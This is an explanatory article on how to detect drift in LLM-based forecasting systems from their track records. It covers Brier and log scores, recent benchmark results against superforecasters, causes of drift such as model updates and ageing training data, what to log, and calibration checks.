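# Detecting drift in AI forecasting systems from their track records

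## AI forecasting systems and how their forecasts are scored

An AI forecasting system gives probabilities for future events, such as an election result, a rise in inflation or an outbreak of fighting. It is usually built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The other parts are search tools, written instructions (prompts), a procedure that merges several answers into one and often a final statistical correction. An LLM-based system reads the news and takes questions about nearly anything, unlike the specialised models that computers have used to forecast the weather for decades. Hedge funds are normally the quickest to buy, according to one developer in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). The start-up Mantic has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with likely scenarios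 for regulation in its sector.

Anyone who acts on these probabilities needs to know whether the system still forecasts as well as its past results suggest. The main evidence is its track record, a dated list of its forecasts and the outcomes known so far. Drift is a change over time in the relation between the forecasts and the outcomes.

### One question, from text to outcome

A forecasting question needs a criterion and a date. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as estimating $P(Z=1 \mid I_t)$, where $Z$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and $I_t$ is the information available before the forecast is made. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) gives an example from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting systems. On 28 September 2025, entrants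 had to forecast whether the Philippines would see more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than in an average 30-day stretch of the previous 360 days. The count comes from ACLED, a database of conflicts and protests, so what counts as a riot is settled in advance. The horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date its question is due to resolve, which here is 90 days.

The clearest example of how a system handles such a question is the one that Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) built at Bridgewater AIA Labs and describe in *AIA Forecaster*. Several agents, each an LLM that can act in steps, search news sources independently and choose each query based on what the last one returned. On the riots question, one agent might look up the counts for earlier Decembers while another finds reports of planned demonstrations.

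Each agent then reasons about the question and produces a forecast. Metaculus, a forecasting website that also runs its own bots, publishes the prompt those bots use for yes-or-no questions. The prompt contains the question, the background, the fine print, a news summary and the date. Before giving a probability, the model must write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo.

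Alur and colleagues found that individual runs are unstable, because an agent may miss a key fact, use the wrong base rate or produce an odd answer by chance. A plain average over many runs was hard to beat. Accuracy fell when an LLM read all the forecasts and chose a final figure, because it gave too much weight to outliers. The researchers had more success with a supervisor agent that finds where the agents disagree and runs new searches to resolve those disagreements. Aggregation is now close to standard, and 86% of the winning bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament combined several forecasts, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses.

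Suppose three agents answer 0.62, 0.70 and 0.75, which average 0.69. This is probably too timid. Alur and colleagues report that LLMs hedge toward 0.5, so that an event with a true probability of 0.85 may get a forecast of 0.6, and they suspect the training that makes models agreeable to human raters. A common remedy is Platt scaling, which stretches the forecast on the scale of log odds:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

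With $a = 1.73$ and $b = 0$, the 0.69 becomes 0.80. Developers usually fit $a$ and $b$ to questions whose answers they already know, so this last step applies a correction learned from past questions to every new forecast. In the bot tournaments that *AI forecasting in 2026* covers, Platt scaling still improved Brier scores on binary questions by 0.016, a large gain for this field.

The system's forecast of 0.80 cannot be scored until the question resolves, meaning that the outcome is settled. For the riots question, that cannot happen before late December. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) gives a live example, a question about the level of norovirus in American wastewater on 1 August 2026. Forecasting had closed, but the company had to wait until August for the outcome. It notes that a developer who changes a prompt today learns in a few months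 whether the change helped, and by then the news, the mix of questions and the competing bots have all changed too. For questions taken from prediction markets, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provisionally scores a pending forecast against the crowd's latest probability, then replaces that score with the definitive one once the outcome is known.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

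Write $p$ for the forecast and $o$ for the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score of one forecast is the squared difference, and a system's Brier score is the mean over its $N$ forecasts:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the forecaster gave an event probability $p$, the score is $-\ln p$ if the event occurred and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it did not. Lower scores are better.

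| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Log, event happens | Log, event does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Let that probability be $q$. The expected Brier score of a forecast $p$ is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

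The forecaster cannot affect the second term. The first term is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise. The expected logarithmic score is $-q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$. Its slope in $p$ is $-q/p + (1-q)/(1-p)$, which is zero only at $p = q$, and the curve bends upward, so that point is the minimum.

Some simple scores, such as the absolute difference $|p - o|$, are not proper. If $q$ is 0.8, an honest forecast of 0.8 has an expected penalty of 0.32 under this score, while an exaggerated forecast of 1 has an expected penalty of only 0.20. Under the Brier score, the honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.16, and forecasts of 1 and 0.6 both have an expected penalty of 0.20.

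The term $q(1-q)$ means that even a perfect forecaster receives a penalty, whose size depends on the questions. No forecaster can expect a score better than 0.25 on coin flips, while almost any forecaster scores close to zero on near-certainties.

The Brier and logarithmic scores diverge for forecasts near 0% or 100%. FutureSearch points out that the Brier score barely changes between a forecast of 3% and one of 0.3%, although the odds differ tenfold. If the event happens, the two forecasts receive Brier penalties of 0.94 and 0.99, but logarithmic penalties of 3.5 and 5.8. A forecast of 0% would receive an infinite logarithmic penalty.

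Proper scores reward both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 80% of the events to which a system gives 0.8 should happen. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a system that forecasts 0.3 every day is perfectly calibrated but does not separate wet days from dry ones. A system that gives 0.6 before every wet day and 0.4 before every dry one discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated, because it rains on all of the 0.6 days and none of the 0.4 days.

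Discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't, usually declines as the forecast horizon grows. According to the Hindustan Times, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters, people with a consistently strong record in forecasting competitions, discriminated as well at 300 days as ordinary forecasters did at 60. Superforecasters are the usual benchmark for AI.

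### Where AI forecasting stands in late 2026

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, directly compares AI with superforecasters. It releases 500 questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Software generates the other half, called dataset questions, from time series such as ACLED's counts or Federal Reserve statistics. In the original design, each dataset question had eight horizons, from 7 days to 10 years. The leaderboard weights the two halves equally, uses a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty, and admits a new system only after 50 days of forecasts. One ranking is for bare models, and the other, the tournament leaderboard, allows search, fine-tuning, ensembles and any other additions by the developer.

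In October 2025 the superforecasters' median forecast still led that second ranking with a score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best LLM, and Bastani and colleagues projected parity for late 2026. In July 2026, a little sooner than projected, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. An entry from the company Cassi AI was at the top. A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters are equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data don't show that either is better. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecaster median, the first time an AI had done so.

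The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that the comparison rests on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable with time. The newest models and the superforecasters have no questions in common, so the institute compares them through a chain of intermediate models, each sharing some questions with the next. It also notes that rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that the wide confidence intervals are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

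Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same criticism more forcefully. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the matter, but it usefully describes the baseline as forecasts from individuals who worked largely alone in July 2024 and did little updating, although teams consistently do better than individuals. Good Judgment also asks whether the leading systems forecast at all or just repackage market prices. Bastani and colleagues' finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt supports this suspicion. But Alur and colleagues found that their system, though less accurate than liquid markets, improved on the market price when they combined the two, which a copy of the price could not do. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results appear to be public as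 of early December.

The second landmark of the year came on 5 September 2026, when an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs took second and fifth place. In the Cup, hundreds of people and bots forecast the same questions over about four months, and those who stay closest to the truth for longest earn the most points. Jeffrey Liang, who lives in Texas, built the winning bot alone and estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The Hindustan Times adds that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and that a four-month contest cannot test forecasts over years.

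FutureEval, Metaculus's bot tournament, provides a tougher human comparison. A team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answers some of the same questions as the bots, which cannot see the Pros' answers. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the Pros had led by 20 points. Individually, four of the ten Pros still finished ahead of every bot. Together with the results from ForecastBench and the Cup, these results make it fairly safe to conclude that AI systems roughly match top human forecasters on short-horizon questions, but not that they are clearly better.

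### An earlier system in an earlier world

These results do not settle whether to trust a system's current forecast, because a forecast can be scored only once its outcome is known. That takes three months on a 90-day horizon and a year on a one-year horizon. If a developer replaces the underlying model on 15 November, the first 90-day question that the new version answers resolves in mid-February. Until then, every new 90-day score measures the old version.

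Such replacements are routine, and their effects are hard to predict. Cassi refined its pipeline between January and July 2026 while competing. FutureSearch ran the same models, prompts and questions through two harnesses (the software that carries out a model's searches and tool calls). With the second harness, GPT-5.5 improved by 0.009 on a score similar to the Brier score. Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change at one setting and got worse by 0.007 at maximum effort, mostly on questions 60 days ahead. Testing only GPT-5.5 would have wrongly suggested that the second harness improved every model's forecasts.

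A system's track record can also change because the world around it changes. Alur and colleagues expect that in markets, the spread of good AI forecasters may make later predictions harder. A past rank can also become outdated even if the system stays the same. A Metaculus bot built on OpenAI's o3 model came second in the spring 2025 tournament. A year later, the o3 bot, with much the same prompt, was outside the top 20. This doesn't prove that it had become a worse forecaster, since its competitors had improved.

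A good track record may also not carry over to the question at hand. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) describes AI progress as an anomaly that top forecasters, both human and machine, have misjudged in the same direction year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of prize problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Some experts regard these errors as one large correlated miss, of the kind good forecasters are bound to make occasionally. Others suspect that starting from a historical base rate and adjusting a little, which works elsewhere, fails when the thing being forecast keeps accelerating.

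## What counts as drift and what causes it

A track record can go out of date because the system or the world has changed, so a definition of drift has to cover both. Let $x$ be a question together with the public information about it at the time of the forecast, $p$ the forecast and $o$ the outcome. Drift is a change over time in the joint distribution $P_t(x,p,o)$, which gives the probability of each combination of the three at time $t$.

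This extends a definition in *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of machine learning on changing data, which considers only inputs and outcomes. That is enough for a model that stays fixed. Developers and suppliers keep changing AI forecasting systems, so the forecast has to be in the definition too. The joint distribution is a product of three factors:

$$P_t(x,p,o) = P_t(x)\;P_t(p\mid x)\;P_t(o\mid x,p)$$

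Here $P_t(x)$ is the mix of questions, $P_t(p\mid x)$ is how the system answers them, and $P_t(o\mid x,p)$ is how often the events happen. If forecasts do not influence outcomes, the last factor is $P_t(o\mid x)$.

One surprising election can spoil dozens of forecasts at once without affecting the next month's, so a single bad night is not drift. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) reports a proposal to count a change as drift only if it lasts for at least two time points, which excludes momentary outliers.

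Degradation is narrower. Give each kind of question a weight $w(x)$, keep the weights the same at all times, and compute the expected score:

$$S_t = \sum_x w(x)\,E_t\big[(p-o)^2 \mid x\big]$$

Degradation is a rise in $S_t$. Suppose a system's expected Brier score is 0.05 on short-horizon questions and 0.20 on long-horizon ones, and the share of short-horizon questions falls from 70% in spring to 30% in autumn. Its average expected score worsens from 0.095 to 0.155 because the mix of questions has drifted. The system has not degraded, since $S_t$, with a weight of one half on each horizon, is 0.125 in both seasons.

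### The standard types, translated

*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes three types of change, following a 2012 classification by Moreno-Torres and colleagues. All three assume a fixed model, so forecasting systems require a fourth type for changes in the model itself.

| Type | What changes | Example in forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate drift | $P(x)$, while $P(o\mid x)$ stays the same | Customers ask more about sport and less about politics |
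| Prior-probability drift | $P(o)$, while $P(x\mid o)$ stays the same | Fewer conflicts break out, but the warning signs before a conflict are the same as ever |
| Concept drift | $P(o\mid x)$ | A five-point polling lead wins less often than it used to |
| System change | $P(p\mid x)$ | A new model gives 0.7 where the old one gave 0.6 |

Terminology varies between papers. *Learning under Concept Drift* uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses "covariate drift" for any change in $P(x)$ and "pure covariate drift" for cases where $P(o\mid x)$ does not change. Pure cases are probably uncommon in forecasting. When a war starts, customers ask more questions about war, and the same evidence about oil prices also implies different outcomes than before. The distinction matters in practice because a new mix of questions is visible at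 once, while a change in $P(o\mid x)$ can't be seen until outcomes arrive.

### Testing the definitions on three cases

Suppose a system forecasts conflicts from reports of troop movements and never changes. Such reports precede 60% of conflicts and also appear in 10% of cases where no conflict follows. As long as conflicts break out in 20% of cases, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.6 after a report and 0.1 without one, and the system forecasts these values. Then a round of peace agreements cuts the base rate to 5%. The correct probabilities drop to 0.24 and 0.02, but the system still forecasts 0.6 and 0.1.

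It is now badly overconfident about conflict. On a fixed mix of cases, with reports in 20% of them, its expected Brier score still improves from 0.120 to 0.085, because rare events are easy to score well on. By the definition this is drift without degradation, although a forecaster who had noticed the peace agreements would score 0.054. If the base rate had instead doubled to 40%, the unchanged system's score would have worsened to 0.194, and a fully informed forecaster would have scored 0.173 at best. Degradation therefore means that the forecasts have become less accurate, which users notice, and not that the forecaster has fallen further short of what was possible.

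The second case is a system that stays calibrated but becomes less informative. For example, a system might give 0.9 to half its questions and 0.1 to the other half, with perfect calibration and an expected Brier score of 0.09. If it gives 0.7 and 0.3 to the same questions a year later and is still perfectly calibrated, its expected score worsens to 0.21. A calibration check would miss this degradation.

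Systems with different problems can also have the same average score. A system that gives 0.9 and 0.1 but is right only 75% of the time also scores 0.21. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, point out that of two LLMs with similar Brier scores, one may be cautious and weakly informative while the other is confident because of false memories. They need different repairs. Moving the overconfident system's forecasts to 0.75 and 0.25 would improve its score to 0.19, but no recalibration can help the cautious one.

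Suppose a system's score improves from 0.12 to 0.11 while its main rival's goes from 0.13 to 0.09. The system has drifted for the better but dropped in the rankings. The o3 bot that fell out of Metaculus's top 20 may be an example. Someone choosing between the two systems should switch to the rival, but someone who only wants to know whether the old system's forecasts are still as good as its record need not worry. Any score relative to rivals or market prices will still have worsened, because those reference forecasts improved more.

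### Ageing training data

An LLM learns from text up to some date, its training cutoff. Search can bring in later news, but the model may still read it with old assumptions about prices, officeholders and how often things happen.

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) give the clearest demonstration that training data goes out of date. They trained small language models from scratch, each on web text from a single year, and tested each model on text from the other years. Prediction errors grew with the gap between the two years, and grew faster when the test text was newer than the training text. However, the models were predicting text, which is a different task from forecasting events.

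For events, the largest body of evidence is Daily Oracle, from *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, ICML 2025). Each day, software picks six news articles, and an LLM turns each into true/false and multiple-choice questions about the event it reports. A question's resolution date is the article's publication date. One question was whether a House committee would vote unanimously, by March 2024, to advance a bill that could ban TikTok.

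The analysis covers eight models and 31,510 questions from January 2020 to December 2024. Average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true/false questions, a relative fall of 21.55%, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple choice, a relative fall of 11.33%. Giving the models up to five retrieved news articles per question often helped, but the downward trend persisted. Accuracy is a cruder measure than the Brier score, because it counts a barely favoured answer as much as a near-certain one.

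The headline figures reflect both forecasting and recall. The five models with known training cutoffs have cutoffs between September 2021 and July 2024, so the answers to every question from 2020 could have been in their training data. A sharper test is whether accuracy declines faster after a model's cutoff than before it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average yearly decline on true/false questions rose from 4.8% before its cutoff to 12.4% after it. GPT-4 declined faster after its cutoff on multiple choice but more slowly on true/false. Across the five models and two formats, the decline is steeper after the cutoff in six of ten comparisons, which is weak evidence that forecasting accuracy declines faster than recall.

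The models used to write the questions also changed in September 2024, from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. This cannot explain most of the decline, since the eight tested models' average accuracy on true/false questions had already fallen from 64.4% in 2020 to 55.2% in 2023. But it may have distorted the final results. Multiple-choice accuracy ended at 51.7%, well above its 2024 average of 48.2%, so the last questions may have been easier.

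Two further results make it hard to attribute the decline to the models' age alone. When the prompt included the source article, so that the models only had to read off the answer, most came close to 90% accuracy, yet their accuracy still fell over the years. Dai and colleagues attribute this to outdated internal representations of language and the world, but a slow change in the questions or articles would produce the same pattern. They also found no clear trend on human-written questions from forecasting platforms. They attribute this to sparse early coverage, a shift toward sports questions in later years, and poor question quality (only 28% of a sample of 50 raw questions were well defined).

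The way questions are written can by itself create or remove a decline. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) drew two kinds of question from the same mathematics and physics papers. Models mostly did worse on fill-in-the-blank questions when the papers came from after their cutoff. On multi-step problems that an LLM had written, they did about two percentage points better with the later papers than with the earlier ones.

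Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, avoided the memory problem by scoring each model only on ForecastBench questions that resolved after its cutoff. Relative to the crowd's forecast, four of five models scored better on the older half of their questions than on the newer half, by 0.044 to 0.061 on the Brier scale. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to recency, meaning that a model legitimately knows more about the months just after its cutoff than about later ones. Ageing would produce this pattern, but the gaps collapsed when they compared all five models over one common window, so some of the effect may come from the questions or the crowd.

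As a model ages, false information about past events may also harm its forecasts more than missing information does. Bhaskara and colleagues asked four frontier models about past prediction-market questions and about open ones. Forecasts were worse where a model was confidently wrong about similar past events, and this association was about three times as strong as the one for events it could not recall. The result is a correlation, and the researchers measured some of the forecast errors against market prices because the open questions had not yet resolved.

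A fixed model's scores can rise or fall on later material. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on dated material. On StreamingQA, a set of questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020, both versions did better on later articles. On SCIDOCA, where a model must identify the paper a passage cites, both did worse on later papers. Neither dataset tests forecasting, but the models did not change, so the material must have produced the trends.

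In a wider test of 19 models on 12 datasets, Thomas and colleagues found that the older a score was, the less well it predicted the next period's score. Using only the latest year's score cut the average prediction error by about a third compared with averaging all past years. An average over a long track record is therefore a poor guide to how a system is doing now, even if nobody has changed the system.

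### Updates, search tools and prompts

Most forecasting systems use a language model rented from a provider, who can change it without notice. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti (2026) warns that these silent updates can break applications, and found that targeted tests caught regressions that did not show up in overall scores. A forecasting system could, for example, get worse at forecasting elections while its average score stays steady.

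*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early study of the problem, compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. It is now mainly of historical interest. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that those versions were openly different, so the comparison could not reveal unannounced changes.

Chauvin and colleagues looked for such changes directly. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, and recorded each model's probabilities for the first piece of text in its reply. Across 189 endpoints they flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They flagged none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change, though one replied that it makes changes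 regularly. The test can detect very small changes, many of which would presumably not make forecasts worse.

A better model can make a system worse, because the parts depend on each other. The recalibration step in the earlier example raised an average of 0.69 to 0.80. Suppose the provider corrects its model's underconfidence, so that the agents now average 0.80 on the same question. The unchanged recalibration step raises this to 0.92. If the true probability is 0.80, the expected Brier score worsens from 0.160 to 0.174.

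Changes to search tools or prompts can shift the forecasts even when the model stays the same. A search engine may rank pages differently or stop indexing a newspaper. Dai and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse with out-of-date articles than with none. Xu and colleagues report that forecasting agents are sensitive to small changes in their input.

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, put the same questions to four models with and without ten news snippets. One question was whether applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. One model answered correctly without news, but with news it mistook MATS for the Mid-America Trucking Show and answered incorrectly. With news, GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance questions rose from 40% to 68%, while DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on entertainment questions fell from 68% to 40%. Each category had 25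 questions, so each of these changes amounts to seven questions. They are also the largest changes in 24 comparisons, so their exact sizes mean little. The experiment also compares news with no news, which is usually a bigger change than an update to a search tool.

### Outcomes that react to forecasts

Forecasts can also change what they predict. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this ruled out valid economic forecasts, because any authoritative forecast would change the activity it described. Content recommendations can be self-fulfilling, while a traffic forecast can turn out wrong because it sends drivers elsewhere.

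*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) has a simple model for each direction. Let $q$ be the probability that an event would have if nobody published a forecast, and $q'$ its probability after the forecast $p$ appears. In the self-fulfilling model,

$$q' = \alpha p + (1-\alpha)q,$$

where $\alpha$ is the forecaster's influence. Suppose a system forecasts 0.9 for events with $q = 0.6$. While nobody reads it, 60% of them happen. Once it has enough followers for $\alpha$ to reach 0.5, 75% happen. The system seems better calibrated without having learned anything.

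In the self-defeating model, extreme forecasts pull the probability back towards one half, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems certain to win:

$$q' = \tfrac{1}{2}\psi + (1-\psi)q, \qquad \psi = 4\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

If $q$ is 0.9 and the system forecasts 0.9, the event's probability drops to 0.64. A forecast of about 0.78 would match the probability that results from it. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, argued in 1954 that such a forecast exists as long as outcomes respond to forecasts without sudden jumps.

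If a small change in the forecast can make the outcome jump, there may be no accurate forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example in which a government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half, and distancing prevents them. A forecast above one half is then wrong because distancing keeps cases low, and any other forecast is wrong because many cases occur without it. The remedy is to forecast separately for each policy, predicting many cases without distancing and few with it.

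These effects become drift when a system's influence changes, for instance because a hedge fund starts trading on its forecasts. Calibration checks may miss these effects. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a forecaster can always find predictions that steer outcomes and still pass demanding calibration tests.

### What to log

Monitoring practice offers little ready-made guidance. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 sources and found none that covered an entire system. But the causes above imply a minimum record for each forecast, besides the question, the probability and the eventual outcome. An invented entry for the riots question might look like this:

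| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecast time | 28 September 2025, 14:05 UTC |
| System version | Exact model snapshot, prompt 14, search tool and settings, three agents averaged, $a = 1.73$, $b = 0$ |
| Information cutoff | Model training: April 2025; latest article available to search: 27 September 2025 |
| Due date | 27 December 2025 |
| Why the question was chosen | Part of a fixed ForecastBench round |

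The time a forecast was made shows whether it came before or after a known change, and the time from then until the due date is the forecast's horizon. Sorting scores only by the date each question resolved would mix forecasts from different versions of the system.

The version field should record more than a model's general name, because the model behind that name can change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek used the name deepseek-chat for several successive models. Of the nine providers examined, five document snapshots that a customer can pin, and only two publish which snapshot each general name currently points to. None lets an outsider verify which model is answering. The developer should therefore also keep the raw answers, so that an unexplained jump in them can at least raise suspicion of a model change.

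The information cutoff needs two dates, one for training data and one for search results, because the two age separately. *Fake Date Tests* (2026), a study of economic forecasting, avoids the term "model's cutoff" because a model's knowledge often doesn't end at the stated training date.

Grouping questions by due date prevents a false alarm about drift. A question about whether a minister will resign by the end of the year can resolve as Yes in March but as No only in December. Anyone who scores only the questions that have resolved by summer will therefore see too high a share of Yes resolutions and may mistake this for drift in the world.

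In a forecasting track record, the reason for choosing each question is the easiest field to leave out and the hardest to reconstruct. If a company starts adding questions whenever the news turns dramatic, its forecasts will probably score worse. Unless the company recorded why it chose each question, nobody can later separate the dramatic questions from the routine ones to check whether the system itself has degraded.

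## Checking calibration

With such a log, the most direct check is whether events still happen as often as the system forecasts. In symbols, calibration means that

$$P(o=1\mid p)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ that it uses.}$$

If calibration was good last year and is poor this year, by more than chance explains, the system has drifted.

### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots how often events happened against how likely the system said they were. The usual method has four steps:

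1. Sort the resolved forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on.
2. For each bin, compute the average forecast and the share of events that happened.
3. Plot the share against the average forecast.
4. Compare the points with the diagonal. A point below it means that events happened less often than forecast.

Most diagrams add a histogram of the forecasts, because a point that rests on four questions means little.

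The choice of bins can determine whether the diagram shows miscalibration. Suppose a system gives 0.58 to 20 questions, of which 16 resolve as Yes, and 0.62 to another 20, of which 8 do. Ten equal bins have an edge at 0.6, so the diagram shows two points, each 22 percentage points off the diagonal. With nine equal bins, all 40 forecasts fall into one bin, and its point lies exactly on the diagonal because the average forecast is 0.60 and 60% of the questions resolve as Yes.

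The number of bins also affects reliability diagrams of real data. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) drew diagrams for 86 day-ahead rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger. For one forecasting method, the diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins looked drastically different. Anyone comparing two quarters of a track record could therefore find drift or not, depending on the bins they chose.

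Isotonic regression fits the best curve that never falls as the forecast rises, and the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes that curve. Take six forecasts of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, with outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. Each forecast starts as its own group. The second group's frequency of 1 is higher than the third's frequency of 0, so the algorithm merges the two and gives both the average, ½. This is still higher than the fourth group's 0, so the algorithm adds that group too, and the average becomes ⅓. The fitted values are now 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1 and 1, which never fall, so the merging stops. The flat stretches of the curve act as bins, and the data alone determine where they begin and end.

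For the European weather centre's ensemble forecasts of rain at Niamey, isotonic regression produced one flat stretch for forecasts from 17% to 38%, where it rained 12.5% of the time, and another for forecasts from 40% to 81%, where it rained 48.1% of the time. The method assumes that a higher forecast never goes with a lower frequency, so in the example of 0.58 and 0.62 it would merge the two groups and put them on the diagonal. This is sensible if the difference between them was luck, but it would hide a real problem if the 0.58s were all about elections and the 0.62s all about inflation.

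Even a calibrated system's curve strays from the diagonal by chance. Dimitriadis and colleagues use consistency bands to show how far. A computer draws new outcomes as if every forecast probability were correct, redraws the curve, and repeats this many times. The band covers the middle 90% of the redrawn curves at each forecast value, so a real curve well outside it is evidence of miscalibration. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) also uses confidence bands, which instead surround the estimated curve and show where the true one plausibly lies.

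If a system uses only a few distinct probabilities, the error of a calibration curve fitted by isotonic regression shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so halving the error takes four times as many forecasts. If nearly every forecast is a different probability, as when a system averages the forecasts of several agents, the error shrinks with the cube root, so halving it takes eight times as many.

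### Numerical checks

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses a binned diagram into one number. With $n_k$ of the $N$ forecasts in bin $k$, an average forecast $\bar p_k$ and an observed frequency $\bar o_k$,

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert \bar o_k-\bar p_k\rvert.$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins, as the reliability diagram does. It is also biased upward in small samples, because taking absolute values turns chance deviations in either direction into positive error. For a perfectly calibrated system with forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, ECE averages about 0.10 with 100 forecasts, 0.05 with 400, and 0.01 with 10,000. If 400 questions resolve in one quarter and 100 in the next, the system's ECE should double without any drift. Comparisons over time therefore need equal sample sizes, or a simulation like the one behind the consistency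 bands to estimate the ECE a calibrated system would get from the same forecasts.

The calibration intercept and slope show the direction of the error. They come from a logistic fit of the outcomes on the log odds of the forecasts, where $q$ is the probability that the event happens given the forecast $p$:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\alpha+\beta\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A slope $\beta$ of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. Statisticians usually measure a general tendency to forecast too high or too low by refitting the intercept $\alpha$ with $\beta$ fixed at 1. The ideal intercept is then 0, and a negative one means the forecasts are too high.

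Platt scaling uses the same formula, so the fit also gives the correction the forecasts need. In the earlier example, an update corrected a model's underconfidence, but the old recalibration step kept multiplying the log odds by 1.73. The final forecasts would then have a slope of 1/1.73, or 0.58.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a model for predicting obstructed coronary arteries, built on patients from 18 centres. Among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, the model had a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. Going by the intercept alone, a stated risk of 70% corresponds to an actual risk of about 45%.

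Stevens and Poppe warn in *Validation of clinical prediction models* that a slope of 1 can go with good or bad calibration. For example, the slope is still 1 if every forecast is too high by the same amount in log odds. Even with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, the calibration curve can bend away from the diagonal and back. For a reliable curve, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without, and they consider it defensible to compute only the intercept and slope for small samples. If a fifth of a system's questions resolve as Yes, 200 events require 1,000 resolved questions, and comparing two periods requires 1,000 in each.

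Spiegelhalter's z, which the statistician David Spiegelhalter introduced in 1986, tests whether the Brier score is worse than the forecasts themselves imply. A calibrated forecast of $p$ has an expected Brier penalty of $p(1-p)$. The difference between the actual and the expected penalty simplifies to

$$(o-p)^2-p(1-p)=(o-p)(1-2p).$$

Adding this up over all forecasts and dividing by its standard deviation under perfect calibration gives

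$$z=\frac{\sum_i (o_i-p_i)(1-2p_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (1-2p_i)^2\,p_i(1-p_i)}}.$$

If the forecasts are calibrated and the questions are independent, $z$ falls between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time in large samples. Forecasts of 0.5 don't affect $z$, because their penalty is 0.25 whatever the outcome.

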